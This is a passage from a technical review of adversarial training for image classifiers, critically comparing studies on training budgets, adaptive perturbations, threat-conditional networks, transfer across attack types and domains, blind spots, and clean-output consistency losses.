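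Later evidence only partly confirms the advantage of a larger training budget. In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, Hou and Liu (2026) trained separate networks at perturbation budgets of 0, 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 and tested each at all five budgets with PGD-20. On CIFAR-10 at a test budget of 4/255, the ResNet-18 trained at 8/255 scored 65.71%, and the one trained at 4/255 scored 65.51%. The wide network did slightly better when trained at 4/255 (68.66%) than at 8/255 (68.15%).

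Hou and Liu also used CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. Across the three datasets, two architectures and test budgets of 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255, a network trained above the test budget did best in 6 of 18 comparisons, never by more than 1.6 points. They conclude that training at the test budget is nearly always best. However, the differences between neighbouring budgets are often small, and they tried only a few training budgets. A network trained at 5/255 or 6/255 might have done better against attacks of 4/255.

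In both studies, training far below the test budget was much worse than training far above it. In Hou and Liu's experiment, a ResNet-18 trained at 1/255 reached 20.50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against attacks of 8/255, 22.6 points less than a network trained at 8/255. Against attacks of 1/255, the network trained at 8/255 was only 6.5 points less accurate than the one trained at 1/255.

### Letting the loss set the budget

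A defender could also vary the budget from image to image. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Strength-Adaptive Adversarial Training*, replaced the fixed budget with a minimum loss ρ that each adversarial example has to reach. Their reasoning was that a perturbation of 8/255 becomes less of a challenge as the network grows more robust, and they blamed this for robust overfitting. For each training image, their program does the following:

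1. It computes the loss on the unperturbed image. If this is already at least ρ, training uses the image as it is.
2. Otherwise, it allows a budget of 2/255 and takes up to three PGD steps, stopping as soon as the loss reaches ρ.
3. If the loss is still too low, it raises the budget by another 2/255 and continues from the perturbed image, until the loss reaches ρ or the budget reaches a set maximum.

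With the usual cross-entropy loss, a ρ of 1.5 means the network gives the correct label a probability of at most 22%. One image may need a perturbation of 2/255 to reach that probability, while another may need 14/255. The method becomes ordinary training if ρ is zero, and if ρ is very large, every image gets the maximum budget, as in standard adversarial training.

Yu and colleagues found that training did not converge on CIFAR-10 when ρ was above 2.2 and the maximum budget was very large. A network that gives all ten classes the same probability has a loss of 2.3, so a network can learn almost nothing from examples this hard.

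The next table gives results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at a test budget of 8/255. The first three accuracies come from the best checkpoint and the last from the end of training.

| Training | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack | AutoAttack at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget of 8/255 | 82.02% | 52.59% | 48.23% | 42.88% |
| Maximum 8/255, ρ = 1.5 | 82.97% | 52.87% | 45.54% | 42.77% |
| Maximum 14/255, ρ = 1.7 | 76.37% | 56.31% | 48.86% | 47.17% |
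| Maximum 20/255, ρ = 1.5 | 71.89% | 56.11% | 45.96% | 44.94% |

Yu and colleagues tried about twenty settings without adversarial weight perturbation, and the one with a maximum of 14/255 had the highest AutoAttack accuracy. That accuracy was only 0.6 points higher than with standard training, and clean accuracy was 5.7 points lower. The benefit was clearer at the end of training, where AutoAttack accuracy was 4.3 points higher because of less robust overfitting. When they added the method to adversarial weight perturbation, AutoAttack accuracy at the best checkpoint rose from 49.96% to 50.67%, and clean accuracy fell by 2 points.

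Yu and colleagues' gain of 3.7 points under PGD-20 may not come from their adaptive rule. Sridhar and colleagues gained 3.8 points at the same test budget only by training a ResNet-18 at a fixed 12/255 instead of 8/255. To find out what the rule adds, Yu and colleagues would have had to compare it with fixed budgets of similar size under AutoAttack.

### Images near the decision boundary

With a maximum of 8/255, the adaptive rule can only weaken perturbations. It weakens them for the images that are easiest to attack, which lowered AutoAttack accuracy by 2.7 points in Yu and colleagues' experiment. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, found that perturbations can be weakened for a narrower group of easily attacked images with almost no such loss. They call an image a boundary sample if the network classifies it correctly but an attack with a tenth of the usual budget, or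 0.8/255, can make the network misclassify it.

Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with PGD at 8/255, leaving misclassified images unperturbed. They then repeated the training with perturbations of 0.8/255 or none for the correctly classified boundary samples. Robust accuracy hardly changed, and clean accuracy improved with the 0.8/255 perturbations. When they instead weakened the perturbations of the other correctly classified images, the network lost much of its robustness.

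This finding settles part of an older disagreement about these images. Some methods, such as GAIRAT, give them more weight in training on the grounds that they are the most vulnerable. Others reduce their perturbations, as MMA training does by adapting each image's budget to its distance from the decision boundary. Neither approach has done well against strong attacks. Wang and colleagues list AutoAttack accuracies on CIFAR-10 of 37.70% for GAIRAT and 37.20% for MMA, compared with 49.89% for PGD training with weight averaging, although these figures come from different papers.

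Wang and colleagues explain their result by arguing that full-size perturbations of boundary samples contain no pattern that a network can learn and apply to new images. In their account, the network instead bends its decision boundary around individual images, which lowers clean accuracy. A simpler possible explanation is that training may rarely move the boundary far enough to protect these images. If a perturbation of 0.8/255 is enough to make the network misclassify an image, the boundary would have to be about ten times as far from that image for the network to resist 8/255. These images would then count as errors at 8/255 whether or not training used full-size perturbations on them. The effect must also depend on the number of boundary samples.

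The 2.7-point drop in accuracy that Yu and colleagues found doesn't contradict this, because their rule weakens the perturbation of every image that reaches the required loss before 8/255, including many that are much further than 0.8/255 from the boundary. Accuracy rose slightly under PGD-20, so it is important to test the boundary-sample result under AutoAttack.

Wang and colleagues used AutoAttack to test their full method, which combines smaller perturbations for boundary samples with a penalty on inconsistent predictions. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the method raised clean accuracy from 82.92% to 83.69% and AutoAttack accuracy from 46.74% to 47.94%. An earlier method that also penalises inconsistent predictions, but keeps the perturbations at full size, reached 83.42% clean accuracy and 47.72% AutoAttack accuracy. The smaller perturbations may therefore account for only a small part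 of the improvement.

### One network for a range of budgets

In the two-feature example, a classifier that knew the attacker's budget could use k = 12 at 0.1 and k = 4 at 0.3. Hou and Liu apply this idea to image classifiers. Their threat-conditional network, or TCN, receives the budget as a second input and adjusts its internal features accordingly. It does this in three steps:

1. It turns the budget ε into a list of sines and cosines, sin(2πωε) and cos(2πωε), with frequencies ω drawn at random before training. This gives the network a richer description of the budget than a single number.
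2. A small network converts the list into a scale Γ(ε) and a shift B(ε) for each channel, which is one of the feature maps that a layer produces.
3. The main network multiplies each channel by its scale factor and adds the shift:

$$h_\varepsilon(x)=\big(1+\Gamma(\varepsilon)\big)\odot h(x)+B(\varepsilon)$$

Here h(x) is a layer's features before the adjustment, and ⊙ is channel-by-channel multiplication. All other weights are the same for every budget. For a ResNet-18, the adjustment adds 4.6% to the number of weights and less than 0.1% to the computation per image classified.

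The adjustments are small on average. No layer's average Γ changes by more than about 0.036, although individual channels may change more. In one early layer, Γ falls from 0.025 at a budget of zero to −0.011 at 8/255, which changes the scale factor from 1.025 to 0.989. Hou and Liu suggest that the smaller factors at large budgets suppress features that an attack can easily disturb.

During training, the program draws a budget at random, makes adversarial examples at this budget, and gives the network the same budget as an input:

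$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon\sim P}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L\big(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,\varepsilon,\,y\big)\Big]$$

The distribution P favours clean images. With N nonzero budgets and a chosen constant M, a budget of zero has probability M/(M + N), and the nonzero budgets share the rest equally. Hou and Liu used four nonzero budgets: 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. With M = 3, about 43% of the draws are clean, and each nonzero budget has a probability of about 14%.

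Clean draws can improve clean accuracy without reducing robustness. On CIFAR-10, raising M from 1 to 3 improved the ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 92.08% to 93.85% and its accuracy at 8/255 from 43.45% to 45.16%. But for the wide network, raising M from 1 to 4 improved clean accuracy by only 0.7 points and lowered accuracy at 8/255 by 4.6 points.

The table compares TCN with separately trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 under PGD-20. "Matching budget" means that TCN received the true test budget.

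| Network | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on clean images | 95.09% | 57.86% | 8.94% | 0.14% | 0.00% |
| Trained at 1/255 | 93.09% | 86.80% | 76.80% | 51.01% | 20.50% |
| Trained at 2/255 | 91.11% | 85.81% | 79.28% | 61.39% | 28.68% |
| Trained at 4/255 | 88.51% | 83.92% | 78.61% | 65.51% | 36.57% |
| Trained at 8/255 | 84.07% | 80.27% | 75.82% | 65.71% | 43.10% |
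| TCN, matching budget | 93.85% | 87.46% | 80.49% | 66.36% | 45.16% |
| TCN, always set to 8/255 | 87.44% | 83.73% | 79.58% | 69.80% | 45.16% |

When its input matched the attacker's budget, TCN did better than every separate network at all four nonzero budgets and lost only 1.2 points on clean images. In practice, a defender doesn't know the attacker's budget, and Hou and Liu leave estimating it to future work. A defender can instead fix the input at 8/255. This lowers clean accuracy by 6.4 points, but TCN still does better than the network trained at 8/255 in every column.

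TCN was 3.4 points more accurate against attacks of 4/255 when its budget input was set to 8/255 instead of the true 4/255, so overdesigning can also help within a single network. For budgets that hadn't occurred in training, Hou and Liu likewise set the input to the next larger training budget. At 5/255, TCN reached 64.04% accuracy this way, compared with 60.05% for the network trained at 8/255.

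Most of TCN's advantage disappears under AutoAttack. The next table compares TCN at the matching budget with networks trained separately for each budget, again on CIFAR-10.

| Network under AutoAttack | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, separate networks | 83.65% | 75.03% | 56.07% | 31.29% |
| ResNet-18, TCN | 84.25% | 73.92% | 54.66% | 25.28% |
| Wide network, separate networks | 85.66% | 77.53% | 63.09% | 37.51% |
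| Wide network, TCN | 86.36% | 76.03% | 52.76% | 24.47% |

Hou and Liu write that TCN matches or beats the best separate network at every budget under all their attacks, but their AutoAttack results support this only at 1/255. At 8/255, TCN's accuracy is 6 points lower with the ResNet-18 and 13 points lower with the wide network. Switching from PGD-20 to AutoAttack at this budget lowers the wide TCN's accuracy by 22 points and the separate network's by less than 8. PGD-20 therefore fails to find many perturbations that fool TCN, possibly because of gradient masking.

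The separate networks are also weak compared with similar networks. The ResNet-18 trained at 8/255 reaches 31.29% under AutoAttack, while Yu and colleagues' standard training gave 42.88% even at the end of training, after robust overfitting had reduced its accuracy. The two groups used similar networks and the same number of epochs, but Hou and Liu's weight decay was 25 times smaller, which could have increased the robust generalisation gap. Better-trained separate networks would be harder for TCN to match.

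The results on the other datasets are mixed. On Tiny-ImageNet, the wide TCN reached 21.82% under PGD-20 at 8/255, below the separate network's 39.61%. On CIFAR-100, the ResNet-18 TCN scored 38.86% at 4/255 in the main comparison, but between 34.19% and 34.48% in another experiment that varied M from 1 to 4. Hou and Liu don't explain the difference. The separate network trained at 4/255 scored 34.30%, so TCN has a clear advantage at this budget only if the higher result is right.

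### Three regimes in a simplified transformer

In *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) proved that the perturbation budget used in training can change how a network solves a task. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and uses attention to weight each patch's contribution to the output. Zhang and colleagues studied a small version with one attention layer followed by a fixed linear layer.

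As in Li and Li's artificial data, one patch of each input contains the class signal and the others contain random noise. Here each input has M patches, and the signals of the two classes are perpendicular vectors of the same length, s. The attacker can move every patch by a Euclidean distance of up to τ. The results fall into three regimes:

- **Small budgets**, up to the order of s divided by the logarithm of the attention layer's width. Training proceeds much as it would without an attack, and attention learns to focus on the signal patch.
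- **Moderate budgets**, above that level but still below some constant times s. The perturbations cancel the difference between signal and noise that attention would otherwise learn from. Attention stays nearly uniform, and the transformer behaves like a linear model. It can still become robust, but this takes M times as many training steps and a stronger signal or more data.
- **Large budgets**, of s or more. Every classifier, however trained, has a robust test error of at least 25%.

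In the small and moderate regimes, the network fits its perturbed training data almost perfectly and still does well on new data. With high probability, its robust test error is at most

$$\exp\!\big(-C\,d\,\mathrm{SNR}^2\,(1-\tau/s)^2\big)$$

where d is the number of dimensions in each patch, SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio, and C is a constant. If the exponent is −20 without an attack, it is −5 at a budget of half the signal's length. The bound then rises from about two in a billion to 0.7%.

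The moderate regime must end before the attacker's budget reaches s. The two signals are √2 × s apart, so an attacker with a budget of about 0.71 × s can move both to the midpoint between them. The two classes then look identical, as in Schmidt and colleagues' proof, and no classifier can be right more than half the time.

The proof needs strong assumptions. The number of dimensions must be far larger than the square of the number of training examples, and the initial weights and learning rate must be very small. The noise must be perpendicular to both signals. Training must also use the exact worst perturbation at each step, not PGD's approximation of it.

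Zhang and colleagues tested the regimes on artificial data with two patches and 25 training examples. The training loss fell to zero at budgets of 0.02 × s and 0.1 × s, but not at 0.5 × s. Attention focused on the signal at 0.02 × s and stayed nearly uniform at 0.1 × s. Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure at 0.5 × s to the large-budget regime, but their theorem for that regime only covers budgets of s or more. A more likely cause is the collapse to a linear model. If the model weighs both patches equally, the attacker's shifts to the two patches add up, and the model can resist only budgets below about 0.35 × s.

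The experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet varied the amount of data and noise but used a single attack strength for each series, so they don't test the three regimes on photographs. The theorems also assume the same perturbation budget in training and testing. The error bound still holds for smaller test budgets, since a weaker attacker can't increase the error, but it gives no guarantee for larger ones. It also doesn't identify the best training budget for a given attack.

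## Attacks of another kind and data from another source

Most adversarial training uses a per-pixel limit (L∞), but an attacker can follow a different rule. Two other kinds of limit are common:

- Under a Euclidean limit (L2), the square root of the sum of all squared changes may not exceed the budget. The attacker can make one large change or many small ones.
- Under a spatial limit, pixels move instead of changing brightness, and the budget restricts how far. An elastic attack moves neighbouring pixels by similar distances, so the image bends smoothly.

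A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values between 0 and 1. Suppose one linear classifier relies on a single value, with a weight of 1, and another relies equally on all 3,072, with a weight of about 0.018 on each. The table shows their margins, which are positive when the answer is right.

| Classifier | No attack | Per-pixel limit of 8/255 | Euclidean limit of 0.5 |
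|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on one value | 0.20 | 0.17 | −0.30 |
| Relies on all values | 1.00 | −0.74 | 0.50 |

The Euclidean attacker can put the whole budget into the one value that matters to the first classifier. The per-pixel attacker is limited in how far he can change each value but can shift all 3,072 at once, which defeats the second classifier. A guarantee at 8/255 per pixel covers Euclidean perturbations only up to a length of 0.03, and a Euclidean guarantee of 0.5 covers per-pixel changes of up to 2.3/255.

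Neither guarantee covers even a small movement. If the left half of the image is black and the right half white, moving the edge by one pixel changes 96 values by 1, their full range. This change has a Euclidean length of 9.8, though a person would barely notice it.

### A matrix of training and test attacks

Early studies of transfer between perturbation types used one budget for each attack. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) tested transfer more systematically in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, using 32 attacks of five types. The types were per-pixel, Euclidean and elastic attacks; L1 attacks, which limit the sum of all absolute changes; and JPEG attacks, which limit changes to the frequency components that JPEG compression uses. They trained ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet classes against each type at six or seven budgets, then tested every network against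 all 32 attacks. In the matrix of results, each row is a training attack and each column is a test attack.

Kang and colleagues used ranges of budgets because budgets for different kinds of change, such as moving pixels and brightening them, can't be directly compared. If one attack's budgets are too large, that attack looks stronger and robustness to it looks harder to obtain. They therefore chose each range by its effects. Training at the smallest budget had to leave accuracy close to that of ordinary training, and the largest had to reduce accuracy substantially or confuse people. When they deliberately chose unequal ranges, the L1 and elastic attacks looked stronger than in the full matrix.

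Elastic training transferred worst. Training with budgets of 4 or more generally raised accuracy under elastic attacks of that size but lowered it under all other types of attack. A budget of 4 allows shifts of up to 4 pixels in each direction before smoothing. Euclidean training transferred better than per-pixel training, with slightly lower accuracy under per-pixel attacks but higher accuracy under every other type.

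The accuracies are probably too high, because each attack aimed at a randomly chosen wrong class and a real attacker could choose the easiest one. Kang and colleagues also doubted that 100 steps of their elastic search fully solved its optimisation problem.

In a follow-up, *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019), Kang, Sun and colleagues introduced four new attacks and found that existing defences gave little robustness to attacks absent from training. *MultiRobustBench* (2023) tested 16 defended networks against nine attack types at 20 strengths each. Average robustness had improved over time, but under the worst of the 180 attacks, every network did worse than random guessing. This worst-case result depends heavily on the strength of the strongest attacks.

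The table shows part of a more recent matrix from *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025), which covers twelve test attacks at one setting each. An image counts in the last column only if the network withstands all twelve attacks on it.

| Training attack | Clean | Euclidean | Per-pixel | Elastic | Recolouring | Average of twelve | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
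| Euclidean | 90.04% | 83.95% | 7.57% | 62.85% | 33.91% | 46.03% | 0.51% |
| Per-pixel | 84.51% | 81.71% | 58.39% | 63.90% | 67.82% | 61.67% | 13.20% |
| Elastic | 89.66% | 77.48% | 0.00% | 78.60% | 12.25% | 32.67% | 0.00% |

Even with the paper's regularisation, an extra penalty during training, elastic training gives no protection against per-pixel attacks. Regularisation raised the elastic network's average accuracy to at most 36.27%, but its accuracy against per-pixel attacks never exceeded 0.03%.

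Here the network trained on per-pixel perturbations did better than the one trained on Euclidean perturbations under nine of the twelve attacks, the opposite of the 2019 result. The budgets may explain this, since the per-pixel network's lower clean accuracy suggests that it trained on stronger perturbations. A matrix with one budget for each type can't separate the effect of the training attack's type from the effect of its strength, which was the reason for using ranges.

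### Rejecting unfamiliar attacks

A defender who can't train on every kind of attack could let the system reject some images. *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (2019) trains a network to have low confidence on adversarial examples instead of classifying them correctly. At test time, the system rejects any image for which the network's confidence, the probability it gives its top class, is below a threshold.

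The method trains only on per-pixel attacks, but the low confidence it teaches is supposed to extend beyond them. This is plausible because low confidence can be the right response to any unfamiliar perturbation, whereas the correct class depends on the image. The paper reports higher clean accuracy than ordinary adversarial training and better robustness to larger per-pixel budgets, Euclidean attacks, attacks on a few pixels and adversarial frames around the image. The test attacks targeted the rejection rule directly by trying to maximise the network's confidence, with up to 50 random restarts and 5,000 iterations.

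Even when rejection works, the system doesn't classify the image, so an attacker who only wants to stop it from answering has succeeded. Any useful threshold also rejects some clean images, and the defence fails if an unfamiliar attack can produce high confidence.

*Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) measured this last problem in a different rejection system. The system keeps an ordinary classifier fixed and adds a second network, the verifier, trained on per-pixel attacks designed to fool both. It rejects an image if the verifier assigns too low a probability to the classifier's answer. The next table covers attacks aimed at both networks and shows how often the system accepted those that fooled the classifier.

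| Data | Clean images rejected | Per-pixel attacks accepted | Euclidean attacks accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5.6% | 57.2% | 95.6% |
| SVHN | 5.1% | 56.9% | 94.5% |
| STL-10 | 5.3% | 51.3% | 37.6% |

The verifier accepted more than half of the per-pixel attacks, although it was trained on such attacks. A threshold on the ordinary classifier's confidence did worse, accepting at least 97% on all three datasets. Without adversarial training, the verifier accepted 99.8% of per-pixel attacks on CIFAR-10. The rejection system therefore depends on adversarial training and can share its weakness against new kinds of attack.

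The size of the Euclidean budget may explain part of the difference between datasets. Vashagh and Razavi-Far allowed perturbations with a Euclidean length of up to 3.0 on every dataset. On a CIFAR-10 or SVHN image, changing every value by 8/255 gives a perturbation of length 1.7, so the Euclidean attack was also larger than any used in training. STL-10 images are originally 96 pixels square, and at that size the same per-pixel change has a length of 5.2.

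### Images from an unseen domain

The attack can also stay the same while the images change. In *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022) trained networks on several source domains and tested them on an unseen target domain. In the PACS dataset, for example, the domains are photographs, art, cartoons and sketches of the same classes. The training loss gave equal weight to clean images and to PGD examples with a budget of 2/255.

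The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack at the same budget. The last two columns show robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy, which is the share of correctly classified images that withstand the attack.

| Data | Robust accuracy, source | Robust accuracy, target | Share withstanding, source | Share withstanding, target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 76.0% | 56.7% | 82% | 75% |
| OfficeHome (household and office objects) | 52.3% | 34.0% | 73% | 65% |
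| VLCS (photographs from four collections) | 58.8% | 47.1% | 74% | 68% |
| TerraIncognita (wildlife cameras) | 52.9% | 4.0% | 74% | 14% |
| CAMELYON17 (tissue images) | 83.3% | 61.0% | 87% | 67% |

Alhamoud and colleagues conclude that robustness carries over to unseen domains. The shares support this for the first three datasets, where robust accuracy fell by 12 to 19 points, but mainly because the networks misclassified more clean images. On TerraIncognita, robustness almost disappeared. The loss on CAMELYON17 is perhaps more worrying, because a test on clean images alone would have missed most of it. In an unseen hospital, clean accuracy fell only from 95.3% to 91.4%, while robust accuracy fell by 22 points.

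Training with TRADES gave higher AutoAttack accuracy than PGD training in the source domains of all five datasets and in the unseen domains. Visual similarity between domains was a poorer predictor of how well robustness would carry over. In a related experiment on PACS, Alhamoud and colleagues calculated how far they could shift or rescale an image with a statistical guarantee that the prediction would stay the same. Photographs differed most from the other domains by a standard measure of image similarity, yet robustness carried over to them best. This may be because the experiment used ResNet-50s pre-trained on ImageNet, which consists largely of photographs.

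### Blind spots near the training data

A much smaller change in the images can also defeat adversarial training. *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) used a network's internal features to measure how far each test image was from its five nearest training images. On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, attacks succeeded more often on images further from the training data.

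They then looked for "blind spots", images that a network classifies correctly but that lie where training gave little protection. To make them, they multiplied each pixel value of an MNIST digit by α, which lowers the contrast, and added β, which makes the image greyer:

$$x'=\alpha x+\beta$$

In this formula, pixel values run from −0.5 to 0.5. The network was trained against changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. Zhang and colleagues also tested a smaller limit of 0.3 × α to allow for the lower contrast, and the table gives those results. The last column shows how bright the attacker can make a pixel that was originally black, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

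| α | β | Clean accuracy | Attack limit | Attack success | Brightest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 98.2% | 0.30 | 9.7% | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 98.3% | 0.27 | 15.2% | 0.32 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 98.4% | 0.24 | 52.3% | 0.34 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 98.4% | 0.21 | 82.5% | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 98.5% | 0.27 | 82.5% | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.10 | 98.5% | 0.24 | 95.5% | 0.44 |
| 0.7 | 0.15 | 98.1% | 0.21 | 99.95% | 0.51 |

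Clean accuracy hardly changed, but attack success rose from about 10% to nearly 100%. On Fashion-MNIST, reducing the contrast by 10% and adding a little grey raised attack success from 6.4% to 56%.

Zhang and colleagues explain the blind spots by their distance from the training data, but distance can't reliably identify them, because the altered images were hardly further away than the originals. The last column of the table suggests a simpler cause on MNIST. Attack success rises steadily with the brightest value a black pixel can reach, and the results at the full limit of 0.3 fit the same order. The network may have learned to treat everything up to about 0.3 as black, which protects original digits but not greyer ones. This would fit the earlier finding by Schmidt and colleagues that a thresholding step helps on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10.

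The blind-spot result seems to contradict Alhamoud and colleagues, who found that much of the robustness survived a change from photographs to sketches. But their budget of 2/255 was about 1/38 of the MNIST budget, which left an attacker less room to exploit a small change in the image. The two studies do conflict on whether distance from the training data predicts robustness, although one measured that distance for single images and the other for whole domains. Robustness from adversarial training can evidently survive a large visible change and fail after a slight one, so neither the size of the change nor clean accuracy can safely replace testing the model with attacks on the new images.

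### Misleading correlations in the training data

A change of data can also expose a network's reliance on a spurious feature, one that correlates with the label in the training data but doesn't determine it. For example, if most water birds in the training photographs appear against water, a network may learn to recognize the background instead of the bird. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi found in 2022 that adversarial training can increase this reliance for Euclidean and L1 perturbations, and for per-pixel perturbations when the spurious feature has a larger scale.

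In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) identified conditions under which the effect reverses. They studied linear classifiers with a core feature, which always matches the label, and a spurious feature, which matches it in most examples. To simplify the analysis, they trained one classifier on clean data, used it to perturb the data once, and trained a second classifier on the perturbed data. They then measured the second classifier's accuracy on clean, balanced data, where the spurious feature did not help predict the label.

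Suppose that the core feature has an average size of 2 and the spurious feature an average size of 1, both with a standard deviation of 1. The spurious feature matches the label in 95% of examples. Wang and colleagues' equations then give the first classifier weights in a ratio of about 2 to 0.7. The two kinds of perturbation have different effects on examples where both features match the label:

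- A limit of 0.1 on each feature reduces the core feature by 5% and the spurious feature by 10%. The second classifier therefore has reason to rely more on the core feature.
- A Euclidean perturbation of the same overall length follows the weights. It reduces the core feature by 6.7% and the spurious feature by only 4.6%, which favours the spurious one.

If the spurious feature were larger than the core feature, perturbations with a limit on each feature would also take a bigger share from the core feature. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' finding that both kinds of perturbation can do harm when the correlation is strong and the spurious feature is easier to learn. Perturbations with a limit on each feature could help if the core feature was easier to learn or the correlation was only moderate.

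Experiments on artificial data agreed with the theory, including those that regenerated the perturbations at every training step. However, the experiments used linear classifiers with only two features, and it is hard to measure how separable the core and spurious features are in real photographs.

The benefit did not appear in the unseen-domain experiments. Per-pixel adversarial training lowered clean accuracy on the unseen domains of all five datasets, for example from 80.2% to 75.3% on PACS and from 44.1% to 27.5% on TerraIncognita. This result looks more like the trade-off from 2022, but the experiments don't directly test the 2026 theory because Alhamoud and colleagues didn't control how often a spurious feature matched the label.

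### Training-specific and generalised robustness

*TWINFUZZ* (Dai, Mo and colleagues, AAAI 2026) distinguishes two kinds of robustness. Training-specific robustness is resistance to attacks from the same distribution as those in training. Generalised robustness is resistance to unseen or stronger attacks. The second term is broad, covering attacks that use a better search, a larger budget or a new type of perturbation.

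Their method, TwinFuzz, generates difficult examples and uses them to fine-tune a network that has already had adversarial training. It works as follows:

1. A standard attack produces adversarial examples, and the method discards any that look too different from the originals.
2. It keeps an example only if the adversarially trained network and a more vulnerable one give the same answer. The vulnerable network is usually wrong on such examples, so agreement suggests that the stronger network is wrong too. This check needs no labels.
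3. It changes the remaining examples further, in a direction that raises the loss, the uncertainty of the prediction and the network's sensitivity to its input.
4. The stronger network trains on the results, which amount to 10% of the size of the original training set.

Dai and colleagues tested TwinFuzz with three attacks. BIM takes repeated gradient steps, much like PGD, MIM adds momentum to these steps, and DeepFool searches for the smallest change that alters the network's decision. The table shows robust accuracy averaged over eleven combinations of network and dataset. RobOT is an earlier method for generating test examples. "Other attack" means that the fine-tuning examples started from DeepFool when the test used BIM or MIM, and from BIM when the test used DeepFool.

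| Test attack | Before fine-tuning | RobOT, same attack | RobOT, other attack | TwinFuzz, same attack | TwinFuzz, other attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 28.6% | 46.9% | 36.2% | 65.8% | 53.6% |
| BIM | 48.1% | 54.8% | 47.7% | 66.3% | 60.7% |
| MIM | 45.5% | 53.5% | 47.0% | 67.0% | 59.8% |

TwinFuzz scored 12 to 19 points higher than RobOT in every column, so its examples helped even against an attack that had not produced them. But changing the attack still lowered TwinFuzz's scores by 6 to 12 points, about as much as it lowered RobOT's. TwinFuzz raised both kinds of robustness without clearly narrowing the gap between them.

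These tests also cover only a small part of generalised robustness. BIM and MIM differ mainly in how they search for adversarial examples, and Dai and colleagues did not test AutoAttack, elastic changes or colour changes. On PACS, with art as the unseen domain, fine-tuning with TwinFuzz raised the ResNet-50's robust accuracy only from 22.0% to 22.4% under BIM and from 13.7% to 17.4% under MIM.

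## Using the network's own clean output as the target

Adversarial training usually gives a perturbed image the same label as the original, even if the perturbation has brought it close to another class. A clean anchor instead uses the network's own output on the original image as the target, either alone or together with the label. The original image is a convenient reference point because it stays fixed during training, while its perturbed versions change with the weights. However, the network's output on the original image also changes during training, and it can be wrong.

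Researchers have proposed this idea under several names, including coupling, consistency and self-distillation. Let f(x) be the network's output on a clean image x with label y, and let x′ be a perturbed version of the image. A training loss can use the clean image in three ways:

- A clean loss, CE(f(x), y), is the usual cross-entropy loss on the unperturbed image. It doesn't involve the perturbed image at all.
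- A coupling penalty, D(f(x), f(x′)), measures how much the two outputs differ. Training can reduce it by changing either output.
- A detached clean target, D(sg(f(x)), f(x′)), uses a stop-gradient (sg), which means that the program treats the clean output as a constant. Training then reduces the difference by moving the perturbed output towards the clean one.

Coupling penalties and detached targets both use a clean anchor, but a clean loss doesn't.

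### What stop-gradient changes

TRADES combines a clean loss with a coupling penalty:

$$\min_\theta\sum_i\Big[\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x_i),y_i\big)+\beta\max_{x_i'}\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x_i)\,\|\,f(x_i')\big)\Big]$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The weight of the penalty is β, often set to 6. The attack searches for the perturbation that changes the output most. The label appears only in the clean loss, so the network learns the class of a perturbed image through its output on the clean one.

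Suppose there are two classes, and the network gives the correct one a probability of 0.9 on the clean image and 0.6 on the perturbed image. The table shows how strongly one step of gradient descent pushes the log-odds of each probability. A positive number means the step increases confidence in the correct class.

| Loss | Push on clean score | Push on perturbed score |
|---|---|---|
| Clean loss | +0.10 | 0 |
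| Label loss on the perturbed image | 0 | +0.40 |
| KL penalty, no stop-gradient | −0.16 | +0.30 |
| KL penalty, clean output detached | 0 | +0.30 |
| TRADES with β = 6 | −0.87 | +1.80 |

With stop-gradient on the clean output, a step of size 1 on the penalty raises the perturbed probability from 0.60 to 0.67 and leaves the clean one at 0.90. Without stop-gradient, the same step also lowers the clean probability to 0.88. In TRADES with β = 6, the penalty pushes the clean score down almost ten times as hard as the clean loss pushes it up. These figures assume the two outputs can move separately, but in a real network the same weights produce both, so a change that raises one often raises the other.

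Neither version of the penalty can replace the label. If the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.3 on the clean image and 0.1 on the perturbed one, a detached target moves the perturbed output towards 0.3, which is still the wrong answer. A network that gives every image the same output has a penalty of zero.

*Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2024) applies this kind of penalty to a network's internal features. The penalty's gradient has two parts. The first moves the perturbed features towards the clean ones, and the second moves the clean features towards the perturbed ones. The paper reports that the full penalty conflicted with the classification loss, which it attributes to the second part because that part can pull good features towards corrupted ones. It also reports that removing this part with a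 stop-gradient resolved the conflict.

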